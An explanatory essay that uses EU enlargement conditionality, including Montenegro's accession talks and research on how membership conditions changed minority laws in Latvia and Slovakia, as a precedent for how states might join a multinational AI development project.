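# EU enlargement conditionality as a precedent for staged accession to an AI project

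## Why compare joining an AI project with joining the EU?

The European Union (EU) is a group of 27 states with a single market, a shared body of law and common institutions that make and enforce that law. Six states founded its forerunner in the 1950s. Twenty-two others have joined since, and one, the United Kingdom, has left. The EU calls taking in new members enlargement. According to the Council of the EU's *How EU enlargement works*, states join once they have met political and economic conditions, and every candidate has to meet the same conditions and complete the same steps.

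Political scientists call this method conditionality. It means giving a state a reward, such as membership, only if the state first meets stated conditions. The applicant is free to decline, but it cannot, at least in theory, take the reward and keep its old rules.

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed that states jointly develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some European governments have now taken a small step in that direction. Any such project would start with only some states, and its founders would have to decide how others could join. The EU has dealt with a version of this problem for half a century.

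### What a joint AI project would be

A joint AI project is a proposal for several states to develop the most advanced AI together under common rules. The members would pool money, researchers and computing power, which developers need in very large amounts to train a leading model. Many of the proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions of AGI vary. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a demanding definition, under which AGI can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The note defines an international AGI project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee.

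Nothing of that kind exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, of which private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The laboratory will be a non-profit company working on models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives its expected start as the second quarter of 2027. EFAI has a modest budget and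 does not claim a monopoly, but its consortium is to be open to further states, so the question of entry will arise there too.

Officials who favour joint development mostly talk about dependence. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told a conference in Paris that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where the risks of dependency were greatest (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. A mid-sized economy that adopts American or Chinese systems, they argue, risks having those states copy its data, withhold the best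 capabilities or cut off service, while one that limits its use of such systems falls behind economically and militarily. They propose that these "bridge powers", which have talent and computing capacity but too little of either to keep up alone, build frontier models together.

It is uncertain whether they could. The *Blueprint* is advocacy, and some of its numbers are generous. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China, but that figure includes anyone born elsewhere who now works in America. Abecassis and colleagues also project that a single leading computing cluster will cost about $10.8 billion in 2027, roughly ten times EFAI's total announced resources, and they concede that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment than bridge powers have planned.

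Safety researchers have different reasons for supporting the idea. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that inspecting an AI system after its developer has built it is too late, because dangerous abilities may appear during training. They propose a global moratorium on advanced AI development outside a single secure international facility. Forethought's note makes a similar but milder argument. A project with at least a short-term monopoly could slow down at dangerous moments, since no rival would be close behind, and shared control would make it harder for one country to use the technology to dominate the others. The note also lists bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power in the project itself as drawbacks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also warns that a successful project could become powerful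 relative to any single member state, and that creating one would require a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination.

These motives point to different memberships. If the aim is to escape dependence on the United States and China, the project can do without both of them. If the aim is to stop a race, it can hardly do without either. (Some governments want neither kind of project and ask only for supervision. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes a statement by 22 leaders in favour of exploring a United Nations institution that would set standards and enable verification. Such a body would develop nothing itself.)

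### Who enters first, who later, and on what terms

MAGIC would begin with a few powerful states, perhaps the United States and China, and an initial coalition of supporters. It would also have to make "early credible commitments that all other nations can participate". A state that signs would have to ban training runs above a set size on its territory by requiring the companies that rent out computing power to prevent them. States that stay outside, or that sign and do not comply, would face export controls on AI chips. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that wide inclusion may come at the expense of security, so they propose that many states join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research. They expect states to join anyway, for a share of the economic benefits and a safer world. They do not work out how the founders would make their early promise credible, and they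 set aside the political feasibility of the moratorium.

Forethought's more complex plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the production of advanced chips. Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and later entrants could buy into a further 23 per cent in stages. The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", including states outside the project so long as they have verifiably not trained very large models without permission and have not attacked a member. Countries in good standing would also get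 access to some of the project's models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The plan would therefore reward states for meeting its conditions even if they never joined.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a state that is willing to invest and follow the rules would be admitted unless the members excluded it by a two-thirds vote. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could block any exclusion. In the EU, by contrast, a state stays out until every existing member agrees to admit it. This makes a large difference to how believable the promise of entry is. Forethought published the plan as work in progress that it does not intend to pursue further, and describes the specifics as almost certainly wrong.

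The *Blueprint* is much vaguer on this point. It leaves the design to the founding members and suggests flexible levels of participation, from founding member to research partner, with attention to national security risks. A government has reason to prefer being a founder, because states that join later do so after the rules are written. Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, presented his country's place in EFAI partly as a seat in the talks about the future of European AI, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

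Starting small also has a drawback. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that if a body governing AI is a club of aligned countries, it can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a body that China has promoted, distinguishes two ideas of membership in AI institutions. One is a club of states that already had something in common before they cooperated on AI. The other is found in WAICO's founding language, which promises openness, equality and respect for sovereignty to any state that wants to join. The EU fits neither model well. It is a demanding club, but any European state that respects its values may apply, and the EU then expects the applicant to change until it fits. This third approach is the most interesting one for a project that has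 to start with a few states but wants to include many.

### The EU as a precedent

No writer on AI governance appears to have explicitly used EU enlargement as a model for admitting states to an AI project. Writers usually cite other precedents. Abecassis and colleagues name CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, along with Airbus, the ITER fusion reactor, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. MAGIC's proponents cite CERN, ITER and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

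Most of these are good precedents for building something together. They are weaker precedents for entry, because they required comparatively little change to a new member's laws and institutions. A state that joins CERN pays a share of the budget and sends scientists, but its courts and company law stay as they were. Both MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would also require a member to keep its own companies from training the largest models and to let others check that it had done so. That would take domestic law, inspection and enforcement, and the EU has the longest experience of setting requirements of this kind. NATO and the World Trade Organization also set conditions for entry, but neither covers as much of how a state governs itself.

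EU enlargement has also prompted a debate about staged accession, in which a state gains rights in steps as it meets conditions. Under the EU's established procedure, candidates reform in steps but receive most of the reward at the end. *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026), by the Belgrade think tank CEP, calls this the binary model. CEP objects that it leaves too little with which to reward reforms along the way or to punish their absence. CEP's *The Initiative for a Staged Accession to the EU* traces the alternative to a first proposal in 2018 and a four-stage scheme in 2021, which CEP developed with the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. According to CEP and CEPS's *Model of Staged Accession to the EU*, candidates would receive more money and more access to EU institutions as their reforms succeed, while existing members would get a temporary limit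 on the newcomers' right of veto.

The EU has not adopted that scheme. It has begun to practise a more limited version called gradual integration, which gives candidates some access to parts of the single market and some extra funding before they join. Emerson and Blockmans (2025), in *How to Radically Simplify and Streamline the EU Enlargement Process*, call the market access modest and complain that the policy adds bureaucracy without directly advancing accession. There is therefore much more evidence about what happens when a group of states makes entry conditional than about what happens when it grants the benefits in stages.

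### The differences

The EU admits states to a legal order and a market, whereas an AI project would give them access to a fast-moving technology that many of its own proponents consider dangerous.

Rights in a market last only as long as the other members honour them, and the EU can end other benefits by suspending a payment or closing a programme. But anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can keep running the model even if the members later vote to withdraw access. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and splitting them among the founders, so that unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders acting together, but only "if technically feasible".

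EU accession and AI development also move at different speeds. Accession takes many years, and most of its conditions, such as independent courts and clean procurement, mean much the same throughout. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. A limit on the size of training runs could be out of date before an applicant had passed the law to enforce it. Abecassis and colleagues think even the precedents they chose would need significant adaptation to move fast enough.

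A candidate for the EU also knows what it has to adopt, because the rules exist before it applies. A joint AI project would have to write its safety rules while admitting members. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence so far supports the safer designs they want such a project to pursue, so it is not obvious what a state would have to show to qualify for membership.

Refusing a state entry is also more harmful for an AI project than for the EU. When the EU turns a country away, that country bears most of the loss in trade, money and influence. A capable state outside an AI project might build a rival system with fewer precautions, or try to steal the weights, which is why Forethought wants to pay non-members for good behaviour. The project may also need one particular state more than that state needs the project, while the EU has rarely needed any single applicant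 that badly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a treaty that restricts AI until a global project exists. If the treaty made the project depend on a certain state's participation, that state would gain considerable influence over how long the restrictions lasted.

EU enlargement can offer evidence about governments more than about technology. A government that receives a conditional offer of membership has to judge whether the organization will keep its word and what it would have to give up at home to comply. After joining, it has to decide whether to keep its own word. Those calculations do not obviously change when membership brings access to AI, although the stakes do.

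### The EU bodies involved

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and checks that members apply them. In enlargement, it assesses each candidate's progress and recommends the next step.

The Council of the EU, usually called "the Council", consists of ministers from the member governments. It adopts most laws together with the Parliament, but its members have to agree unanimously on enlargement.

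The European Council is a separate body, despite its name. It brings together the member states' heads of state or government, who set the EU's general direction and take the largest political decisions, including whether to recognise a state as a candidate.

EU citizens elect the European Parliament directly. No state can join without its consent.

In the EU, the Commission examines the candidate, and the member governments decide what to do with its findings. Under Forethought's draft, the members vote on whether an outside country is in good standing, so the same states would judge whether a country had earned the reward and then grant it.

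## How does a country join the EU?

Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, joining the EU requires little more than an application to the Council, the Council's unanimous agreement, the Parliament's consent, and a treaty with the applicant that every member state ratifies. The article contains nothing about screening, chapters or benchmarks. The member governments and the Commission added those over successive rounds of enlargement, often to provide a check that the previous round had lacked.

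### From application to talks

When the Council receives an application, it asks the Commission for an opinion. The Commission sends the applicant a long questionnaire covering areas such as its courts and farms, and uses the answers to judge how close the country is to meeting the conditions of membership.

The European Council set those conditions in Copenhagen in June 1993, when the formerly communist states of central and eastern Europe wanted to join. Its conclusions require a new member to have:

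- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities;
- a functioning market economy that can cope with competition inside the EU;
- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the aims of political, economic and monetary union.

In practice, the legal part of the Copenhagen criteria requires a candidate to adopt and apply the acquis, the whole body of EU law. The Copenhagen conclusions also mention the EU's own capacity to absorb new members, which a candidate cannot control. In 1995 the European Council added that a candidate must adapt its administration, since laws are of little use without officials who can apply them.

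A government could argue for years about whether its institutions are stable. Much of the later procedure exists to replace that argument with narrower tests.

If the Commission's opinion is favourable, the European Council can recognise the applicant as a candidate. Candidate status has political value but does not start negotiations. To start them, the members must take another unanimous decision and adopt a negotiating framework, which sets out the principles of the talks and the grounds for suspending them.

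The candidate has to accept the acquis as it stands, so the negotiations are mostly about how quickly it will adopt the rules, how the EU will verify that it has, and whether some rules need a transitional period after accession. The negotiations take place in an accession conference between the candidate's ministers and representatives of all the member states.

### Chapters and benchmarks

The work begins with screening. Commission officials explain the acquis to the candidate one chapter at a time, the candidate's officials present their own laws, and the Commission reports on the gaps. Where a gap is large, the members can set an opening benchmark, such as an action plan that the government must adopt before talks on the chapter begin. They also set closing benchmarks, which usually require the candidate to pass the necessary laws and show that it can enforce them.

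Once the Commission considers the closing benchmarks met, it drafts a common position for the member states. If they all accept it, the conference provisionally closes the chapter. The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026) cites the Council's explanation that no agreement on a chapter is final until there is an overall agreement on all of them, and that the EU may return to a chapter if necessary. Monitoring continues in the meantime, so a candidate that closes a chapter early has to keep up with later changes to EU law.

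There are 35 chapters, but officials normally count progress out of 33. Chapter 34 covers institutions, for example how many seats the new member will have in the European Parliament. Chapter 35 is a residual chapter for "other issues". Neither contains a body of EU law with which a candidate could align its own, so the parties generally settle them at the end. (Serbia is an exception, because the EU uses chapter 35 to monitor its relations with Kosovo.)

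Libnanews' *Montenegro* (2026) lists the steps that remain after the last negotiating chapter closes: the Commission gives its view on whether the country is ready for membership, the member states unanimously approve admission, the Parliament consents, and the parties sign and ratify the accession treaty. Setting a date for one step does not set the date of the next.

### How often one member can block

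The largest decisions need unanimity, which nobody disputes. In *The State of EU Enlargement at the Outset of 2026*, Blockmans and Emerson (2026) name three: opening a candidacy, agreeing the terms of an accession treaty and ratifying it. They object to the vetoes that member states can also use "at every small intermediate step". Article 49 does not require these vetoes, which result from how the members have chosen to run the talks.

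Blockmans and Emerson do not count the steps, but the number of chapters sets a minimum. If the members open and close 33 chapters one by one, they take 66 unanimous decisions. Candidate status, the start of talks, the negotiating framework, the interim review of the rule of law, the treaty and its ratification bring the total to more than 70. If the members open the chapters in six clusters and close them one by one, they take 39 decisions, or about 45 with the same additions. Both totals are higher if the members also vote on whether a candidate has met an opening benchmark.

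A member state can use any of these occasions to raise a matter unrelated to the acquis, so a chapter can stay open even if the Commission's assessment is entirely favourable.

### The 2020 methodology

In February 2020, after repeated vetoes had delayed North Macedonia's bid to join, the Commission proposed a revised procedure in *Enhancing the accession process*. The Council endorsed it the following month.

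The best-known change grouped the 33 chapters into six clusters: fundamentals; the internal market; competitiveness and inclusive growth; the green agenda and sustainable connectivity; resources, agriculture and cohesion; and external relations. The members now open all the chapters in a cluster together but still close them one by one.

Candidates open the fundamentals cluster first and close it last. It contains chapter 23, on the judiciary and fundamental rights, chapter 24, on justice, freedom and security, and the chapters on public procurement, statistics and financial control. The Commission also uses it to assess the economy, democratic institutions and public administration. A candidate cannot provisionally close any other chapter until it meets the interim benchmarks that member states set for chapters 23 and 24. This stops a government from completing the easy technical chapters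 without reforming its courts.

The Commission also wanted stronger political steering, through more frequent summits and ministerial meetings and a larger role for member states in monitoring reforms. This was partly a concession to governments that thought enlargement had been left too much to Commission officials. It may also have given those governments more opportunities to interfere.

The last major change made the process reversible. If a candidate stagnates for a long time or slides back, the members can pause talks in particular areas or suspend all talks. They can also reopen closed chapters, reduce EU funding (though not support for civil society) and withdraw benefits such as access to EU programmes. The Commission suggested simplified voting for such decisions, including reverse qualified majority, under which its proposal takes effect unless a qualified majority votes against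 it. A qualified majority is at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

Montenegro's 2012 negotiating framework already allowed negotiations to be suspended. For a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values, the Commission recommends suspension, on its own initiative or at the request of a third of the member states. The Council decides by qualified majority, so suspending a candidate is formally easier than letting it advance.

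Even so, the EU appears never to have used the 2020 provisions to suspend a candidate's talks or reopen a closed chapter, although it has had difficult candidates. The Brussels Times, reporting on the Commission's assessments of November 2026, describes Turkey's negotiations as at a standstill since 2018, Serbia's as without substantive progress over the past year, and Georgia's accession process as "de facto halted" before negotiations had begun. The EU did take measures against Kosovo, which is not yet a candidate, but it did so outside accession talks and has since lifted the measures.

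The most likely explanation is that the members rarely need the formal procedure. Every step forward requires all of them to agree, so any one member can stop the talks by withholding its agreement. This is less embarrassing for everyone than a vote to suspend, but it is also less useful to the candidate, because under a formal suspension the Commission would have to propose conditions for resuming the talks.

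### Montenegro, from 2008 to 2028

Montenegro, a country of about 630,000 people, has gone further through this procedure than any other current candidate.

| Date | Step | Chapters provisionally closed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2008 | Montenegro applies | – |
| December 2010 | The European Council grants candidate status | – |
| 29 June 2012 | Talks begin | 0 |
| December 2013 | Chapters 23 and 24 open | 2 |
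| June 2020 | The last of the 33 chapters opens | 3 |
| June 2024 | Montenegro passes the interim review of the rule of law | 3 |
| 16 December 2025 | The conference closes five chapters in one day | 12 |
| 14 July 2026 | Competition policy and customs union close | 18 |
| 12 October 2026 | Economic policy, statistics and social policy close | 21 |
| 4 November 2026 | The Commission publishes its annual report | 21 |
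| 6 November 2026 | Free movement of goods and food safety close | 23 |
| 19 November 2026 | Taxation and regional policy close | 25 |
| June 2027 | Planned signature of the accession treaty | |
| 2028 | Montenegro's target for membership | |

Montenegro closed three chapters in its first twelve years of talks and 22 in the two and a half years after that. The rule on interim benchmarks explains some of this. The Council of the EU agreed in May 2021 to apply the revised methodology to Montenegro and Serbia. All of Montenegro's chapters were open by then, so the clusters made little difference, but chapters that were more or less ready could not close until Montenegro met the interim benchmarks for its courts and prosecutors. Montenegro also had several unstable governments between 2020 and 2023, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the member states keener on enlargement,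 so the methodology does not fully explain the change in pace.

The Commission began preparing for Montenegro's membership before the accession talks had ended. In June 2026 it proposed the budget arrangements that would apply on accession, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents financial package for Montenegro's EU accession* (2026). A Council working group had started work on the accession treaty that spring.

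### What one rule-of-law benchmark demanded

When the members opened chapters 23 and 24 with Montenegro in December 2013, they set 83 interim benchmarks. Many required a law or a new institution, but one of the more demanding required an initial track record of effective investigations, prosecutions and convictions in corruption cases, including cases against senior people. Prosecutors have to bring cases against influential people and judges have to decide them, so a parliament cannot meet such a benchmark by passing a law.

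The government reported to the Commission on its action plan. The Commission compared those reports with figures for indictments, final judgments and confiscated assets, and sent legal experts from member states to examine the institutions. The figures alone were not decisive, since a prosecutor can produce many convictions by pursuing minor officials. The Commission published its findings in annual reports and updated the member states between reports through informal working documents called "non-papers".

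Montenegro took more than ten years to pass the interim review. In the next phase of the talks, the closing benchmarks applied and the Commission judged progress only by concrete, measurable results, according to Diplomacy & Commerce's *From Frameworks to Footprints*.

Montenegro achieved those results quickly, at least on paper. MINA's *EC* (2026), a Montenegrin news agency's report on the non-paper of June 2026, records continued progress, but the Commission still wanted the remaining laws passed and more administrative capacity in the judiciary and in the fight against corruption and organised crime. Four months later, Montenegro's minister of European affairs, Maida Gorčević, announced that the government had reported on the closing benchmarks for every remaining chapter (European Western Balkans' *Maida Gorčević* (2026)). In November the Commission agreed that Montenegro had met all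 the benchmarks.

According to Libnanews, the Commission's reasons for this included constitutional changes that strengthened the independence of judges and prosecutors, and new appointments to vacant seats on the Constitutional Court. But the Commission criticised parliament for passing much of its accession legislation under urgent procedures, and wanted more work on international recommendations about elections. It is hard to tell from outside whether Montenegro had nearly finished in June or the Commission became more lenient as the deadline approached.

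Blockmans and Emerson complain that neither the Commission nor the Council will say how prepared a country must be to join. They converted the Commission's 2025 assessments into scores from 1 to 5 and gave Montenegro 3.4 overall and 3.5 for the rule of law and rights. Their informed guess was that accession would require about 4, since member states close chapters at roughly that level, and they thought Montenegro might need a year beyond its 2026 target for completing the talks. Even when a benchmark specifies in detail what a government has to do, the Commission can still have considerable discretion in judging whether the government has done enough.

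### What remains

In late November 2026, eight of Montenegro's 33 chapters were still open. The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) counts ten, presumably because it includes chapters 34 and 35, and describes the talks as slightly behind the Commission's schedule. The Commission published such a schedule, called an "indicative roadmap", for each of the four most advanced candidates on 4 November. Таралеж's *Черна гора трябва да приключи преговорите за членство в ЕС* (2026) reports that the draft scheduled energy and transport to close in November, and chapters 23 and 24 to close in December with the last group. Energy and transport were still open after the conference of 19 November, but regional policy closed a month early.

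The larger uncertainty is Croatia, a member since 2013. In October it presented a paper on disputes that it wants Montenegro to settle before accession, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Nächstes EU-Mitglied* (2026). Montenegro's president, Jakov Milatović, counts eight issues and considers two resolved. The unresolved ones include the land and sea border. He is willing to go to arbitration or an international court, and he cites the Commission's view that bilateral disputes should not obstruct accession (Report's *Montenegro targets EU accession treaty in summer 2027*, 2026). Unlike Croatia, however, the Commission has no vote on the matter.

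Even if the talks end on time, all 27 members and Montenegro still have to ratify the treaty under their own constitutions. This stage took about two years for Croatia, and Blockmans and Emerson expect it could take longer now because Euroscepticism has risen in some member states. In France, ratification needs either a three-fifths majority in parliament or a majority in a referendum. The Commission would keep monitoring Montenegro during ratification. It also wants the treaty to include a clause that would let the EU postpone entry if the country suffered a serious setback that could not be corrected in any other way.

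## When does the promise of membership change behaviour?

A candidate's government knows from its benchmarks what it must do, but it may still decide that membership is not worth the trouble. In 1998 Latvia opened citizenship to stateless children after refusing for years. Around the same time, Slovakia's prime minister let his country miss the first round of accession talks rather than loosen his hold on power. Political scientists have tried to explain such differences since the late 1990s, mostly with evidence from the formerly communist states that joined in 2004 and 2007.

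### The external incentives model

Most of them test the external incentives model, which Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier published in 2005. It treats accession as a bargain in which the government compares the reward with what it would lose by complying. If the government refuses, the EU withholds the reward and normally does nothing else. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2017) restates the model and reviews a decade of research on it.

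Under the model, a government will do more for a large reward than for a small one. Membership brings subsidies and votes, so it is worth more than a trade agreement. The government will also do more for a reward it expects soon.

Clear conditions help too. A government that does not know exactly what the EU wants may delay, do too little or pass the wrong law. It also needs to know which conditions matter most. If the EU says that talks will not start until a particular law changes, ministers have a reason to change that law first.

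The government must also believe that the EU will admit the country if it complies (a credible promise) and keep it out if it does not (a credible threat). The less the EU needs a candidate, the more credible the threat becomes, but the promise becomes less credible because admitting a country takes effort. As talks advance, the EU spends money and effort on preparing the candidate, so the promise becomes more credible and the threat less so. Both are more credible when the member states agree and treat all candidates alike, and less credible when another power offers similar benefits on easier terms.

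Adoption costs are what the government or powerful domestic groups lose by meeting a condition. A government may lose an election or a coalition partner. Courts, companies or parties that stand to lose may be able to block the reform. Some governments are willing to reform but lack the money or trained officials. Others want the reform for their own reasons and welcome an EU demand that helps them overcome opponents at home.

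Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier contrast this model with two others. In social learning, a government adopts EU rules because it regards the EU as a legitimate authority and comes to think the rules are right. If this were the main mechanism, patient persuasion by respected officials should work without any reward. In lesson-drawing, a government adopts the rules because they solve a problem at home, whatever the EU offers. If lesson-drawing were the main mechanism, reforms should follow domestic needs more than the EU's calendar.

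In their original studies, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that the candidates adopted EU rules only selectively before the EU offered membership, and mainly because of its conditions afterwards. The other two mechanisms mattered mostly where membership was not at stake. Politicians' statements are not always enough to distinguish the mechanisms, because a minister convinced by an argument may still find it useful to tell voters that the EU left the government no choice.

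### The bargain as a calculation

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier state their model in words. The following inequality is a simplified illustration and not their own formula, but it helps to show how the parts of the bargain interact. A government complies if

V × d^t × (p − q) > C

where:

- V is the value of membership to the government;
- d is the yearly discount factor, meaning the share of its value that a reward keeps for each year of delay;
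- t is the number of years until entry;
- p is the chance of entry if the government complies;
- q is the chance of entry if it does not;
- C is the adoption cost, in the same units as V.

Suppose membership is worth 100, the annual discount factor is 0.9 and entry is five years away. Membership is then worth about 59 today. If complying raises the chance of entry from 0.1 to 0.8, complying is worth about 41 to the government, which will therefore accept a loss of 30 in order to comply. Suppose the government then concludes that the EU needs it and may well admit it anyway, so that q, the chance of entry without complying, rises to 0.5. Complying is now worth about 18, and the government refuses, although it wants to join as much as before.

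A fall in p from 0.8 to 0.4 would have had the same effect as that rise in q. The EU can therefore lose influence by seeming either too eager or too reluctant to admit a country. Delay can also weaken that influence. With the original values of p and q, the government complies if it expects to wait eight years, but not nine.

The inequality has no separate term for clarity, but vague conditions lower p because the government cannot be sure that its reforms will count. V, d and C describe the people in power, not the country as a whole. A country may benefit greatly from independent courts even if its ministers would be among the first to be prosecuted. A prime minister who faces an election in two years may care little about a benefit that is ten years away.

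C can also be zero or negative, because some governments want the reform anyway. They would comply whatever the EU did, and in retrospect they look just like governments that complied because of the EU. This is the main difficulty in testing the model.

### Minority laws in four countries

Kelley's *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004) dealt with this difficulty by comparing decisions within countries. She followed laws on citizenship, language, education and other minority issues in Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia from 1991 to 1999, and interviewed 76 people who had taken part in the events or knew them closely. She divided the record into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government.

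Three European organisations tried to influence these laws: the EU, the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and none of the four countries belonged to it at the start of the period. All four had already joined the OSCE, so it could not offer them membership and had to rely on persuasion. No organisation intervened in 20 cases. In 25 they used only persuasion, praise or criticism, and in 19 they also explicitly made membership depend on the law.

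The resulting law fully met international standards in two of the 25 cases where the organisations used persuasion alone, and in almost three-quarters of the cases where they added a membership condition. Membership conditions often worked even where domestic opposition was strong. Kelley's statistical model estimated that persuasion alone had a 3 per cent chance of full success against strong opposition, and that adding a membership condition raised this to 57 per cent. The 57 per cent figure is imprecise because only twelve cases combined strong opposition with a membership condition, seven of which produced a change of policy.

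Kelley found that the organisations intervened more often where opposition was high, which makes it harder to dismiss her result as a product of choosing easy cases. But this addresses only the choice of issues. All four countries wanted to join the EU, so her cases are little guide to how a government that cared less about membership would react.

The organisations also never used conditionality without persuasion, so Kelley could not observe how well conditionality works alone. She thinks the conditions supplied most of the motivation, while OSCE and Council of Europe officials often shaped the content of the law. The EU seldom dictated the wording and relied on the other two organisations for expertise.

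#### Latvia's citizenship law

When Latvia regained its independence in 1991, it restored citizenship only to people who had been citizens before 1940 and to their descendants. This left about 700,000 residents, most of them Russian speakers, without citizenship. The OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities, Max van der Stoel, visited in April 1993 with a list of recommendations, but these had little effect. By early 1994 parliament was considering a quota that would have allowed only about 2,000 people a year to become citizens.

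The Council of Europe told Latvia that it could not join with a law that set quotas on naturalisation. Parliament passed the quotas in June 1994 anyway. The prime minister, Valdis Birkavs, asked the president to send the law back to parliament and said, "We shall not allow this law to bar our way to Europe." In July parliament replaced the quotas with "windows", a timetable under which different groups of residents could apply in different years. The Council of Europe then recommended Latvia for membership.

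Other problems remained, including children who had no citizenship. The European organisations raised these problems for several years without making admission depend on them, and Latvia did little. In 1998, after the EU had linked the main issues to accession, Latvia abolished the naturalisation windows and allowed stateless children to become citizens.

The country, the issue and most of the advice stayed the same, and Latvia made each concession when an organisation made it a condition of membership. The first was a response to the Council of Europe and the second to the EU. The Council of Europe had much less to offer than the EU (V was modest), but entry was close (t was short) and Latvia could not expect to get in if it kept the quotas (q was close to zero).

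The Council of Europe was more lenient with Romania. It invited Romania to join in 1993 while urging it to pass a law on national minorities as soon as possible. After Romania joined, its government made further promises but never passed the law, although later governments put several of the law's provisions into other legislation. Romania was already a member, so complying could no longer improve its chance of admission.

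Estonia's parliament also resisted for years before it agreed to give stateless children citizenship. The OSCE had recommended this since 1992. In July 1997 the Commission raised the matter in its report on Estonia's application. That December, a few days before EU leaders were to choose which countries to invite to accession talks, the government decided to discuss an amendment. Parliament rejected the amendment twice in early 1998 and passed it in December 1998, a month after the Commission had criticised the delay. One member of parliament told Kelley that she changed her vote because of the link to EU membership.

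#### Slovakia under Mečiar

Vladimír Mečiar, Slovakia's prime minister for most of the period from 1992 to 1998, used nationalist rhetoric against the country's Hungarian minority and governed from late 1994 with the Slovak National Party. In 1996 his coalition passed amendments to the penal code that would have allowed courts to imprison people for organising "subversive" rallies. The EU criticised the amendments and reminded Slovakia that it had applied for membership. President Michal Kováč, an opponent of Mečiar, returned the law to parliament twice. In February 1997, a few months before the Commission was due to assess Slovakia's application, the opposition defeated the amendments with the help of defectors from Mečiar's party and one of its allies.

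Slovak politicians told Kelley that foreign criticism had been crucial to this defeat. But the president and the opposition had also fought the law for a year, and Mečiar gave way on little else. He refused to let schools issue bilingual certificates, insisted on changing the election law and did not pass a law on minority languages. In 1997 the Commission concluded that Slovakia did not meet the political criteria for membership, and the EU left it out of the first group of formerly communist states to start talks. Even then Mečiar did not change course. He lost power after the 1998 election, and the next government, which included a Hungarian party, restored the bilingual certificates and passed a minority language law.

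*Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* compares Slovakia with Latvia and attributes their different responses to conditionality to their party systems. Conditionality produced lasting compliance where the major parties were liberal or where liberal and anti-liberal parties competed for power, but it failed under anti-liberal governments. Latvia's nationalists disliked the citizenship reforms, but they could lose the vote and still compete in the next election. In Slovakia, fair elections and an unhindered opposition threatened Mečiar's hold on office, so he probably stood to lose more by complying than the EU could offer in return.

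Kelley's figures are consistent with this. Of the 17 cases under Mečiar or Romania's president Ion Iliescu, 12 ended with a law that did not meet international standards, and only three ended with a law that fully met them.

The EU may still have affected Slovakia by influencing who governed it. Kelley attributes the presence of minority parties in the Slovak government of 1998 partly to Western influence. If the prospect of joining was part of that influence, it changed Slovakia's behaviour without changing Mečiar's. The inequality does not cover this effect because it describes only the choice that a given government makes.

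### Thirty-six countries

Kelley's evidence covers one policy area in four countries. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood*, studied democracy in 36 countries of eastern Europe and the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004. They asked whether the EU had received credit for democracy that economic development would have brought about anyway. Richer and better-educated societies are more likely to be democratic, which political scientists call modernisation, and richer countries are also more attractive to the EU as members.

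The researchers graded the EU's offer to each country in each year by size, from nothing through partnership and association to membership, and by credibility. They then compared the offer with the country's political-rights rating four years later from Freedom House, an American research organisation. They chose four years because voters in most countries would have had a chance to change the government by then. To separate the EU's influence from other causes, they took account of income, life expectancy, trade with the EU and the number of democratic neighbours.

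*EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz, 2007), an earlier version of the study, reports the detailed results from 388 yearly observations. In the simplest estimate, a country with a credible offer of membership scored more than three points higher on a seven-point scale than a country to which the EU offered nothing tangible. Smaller offers had inconsistent effects.

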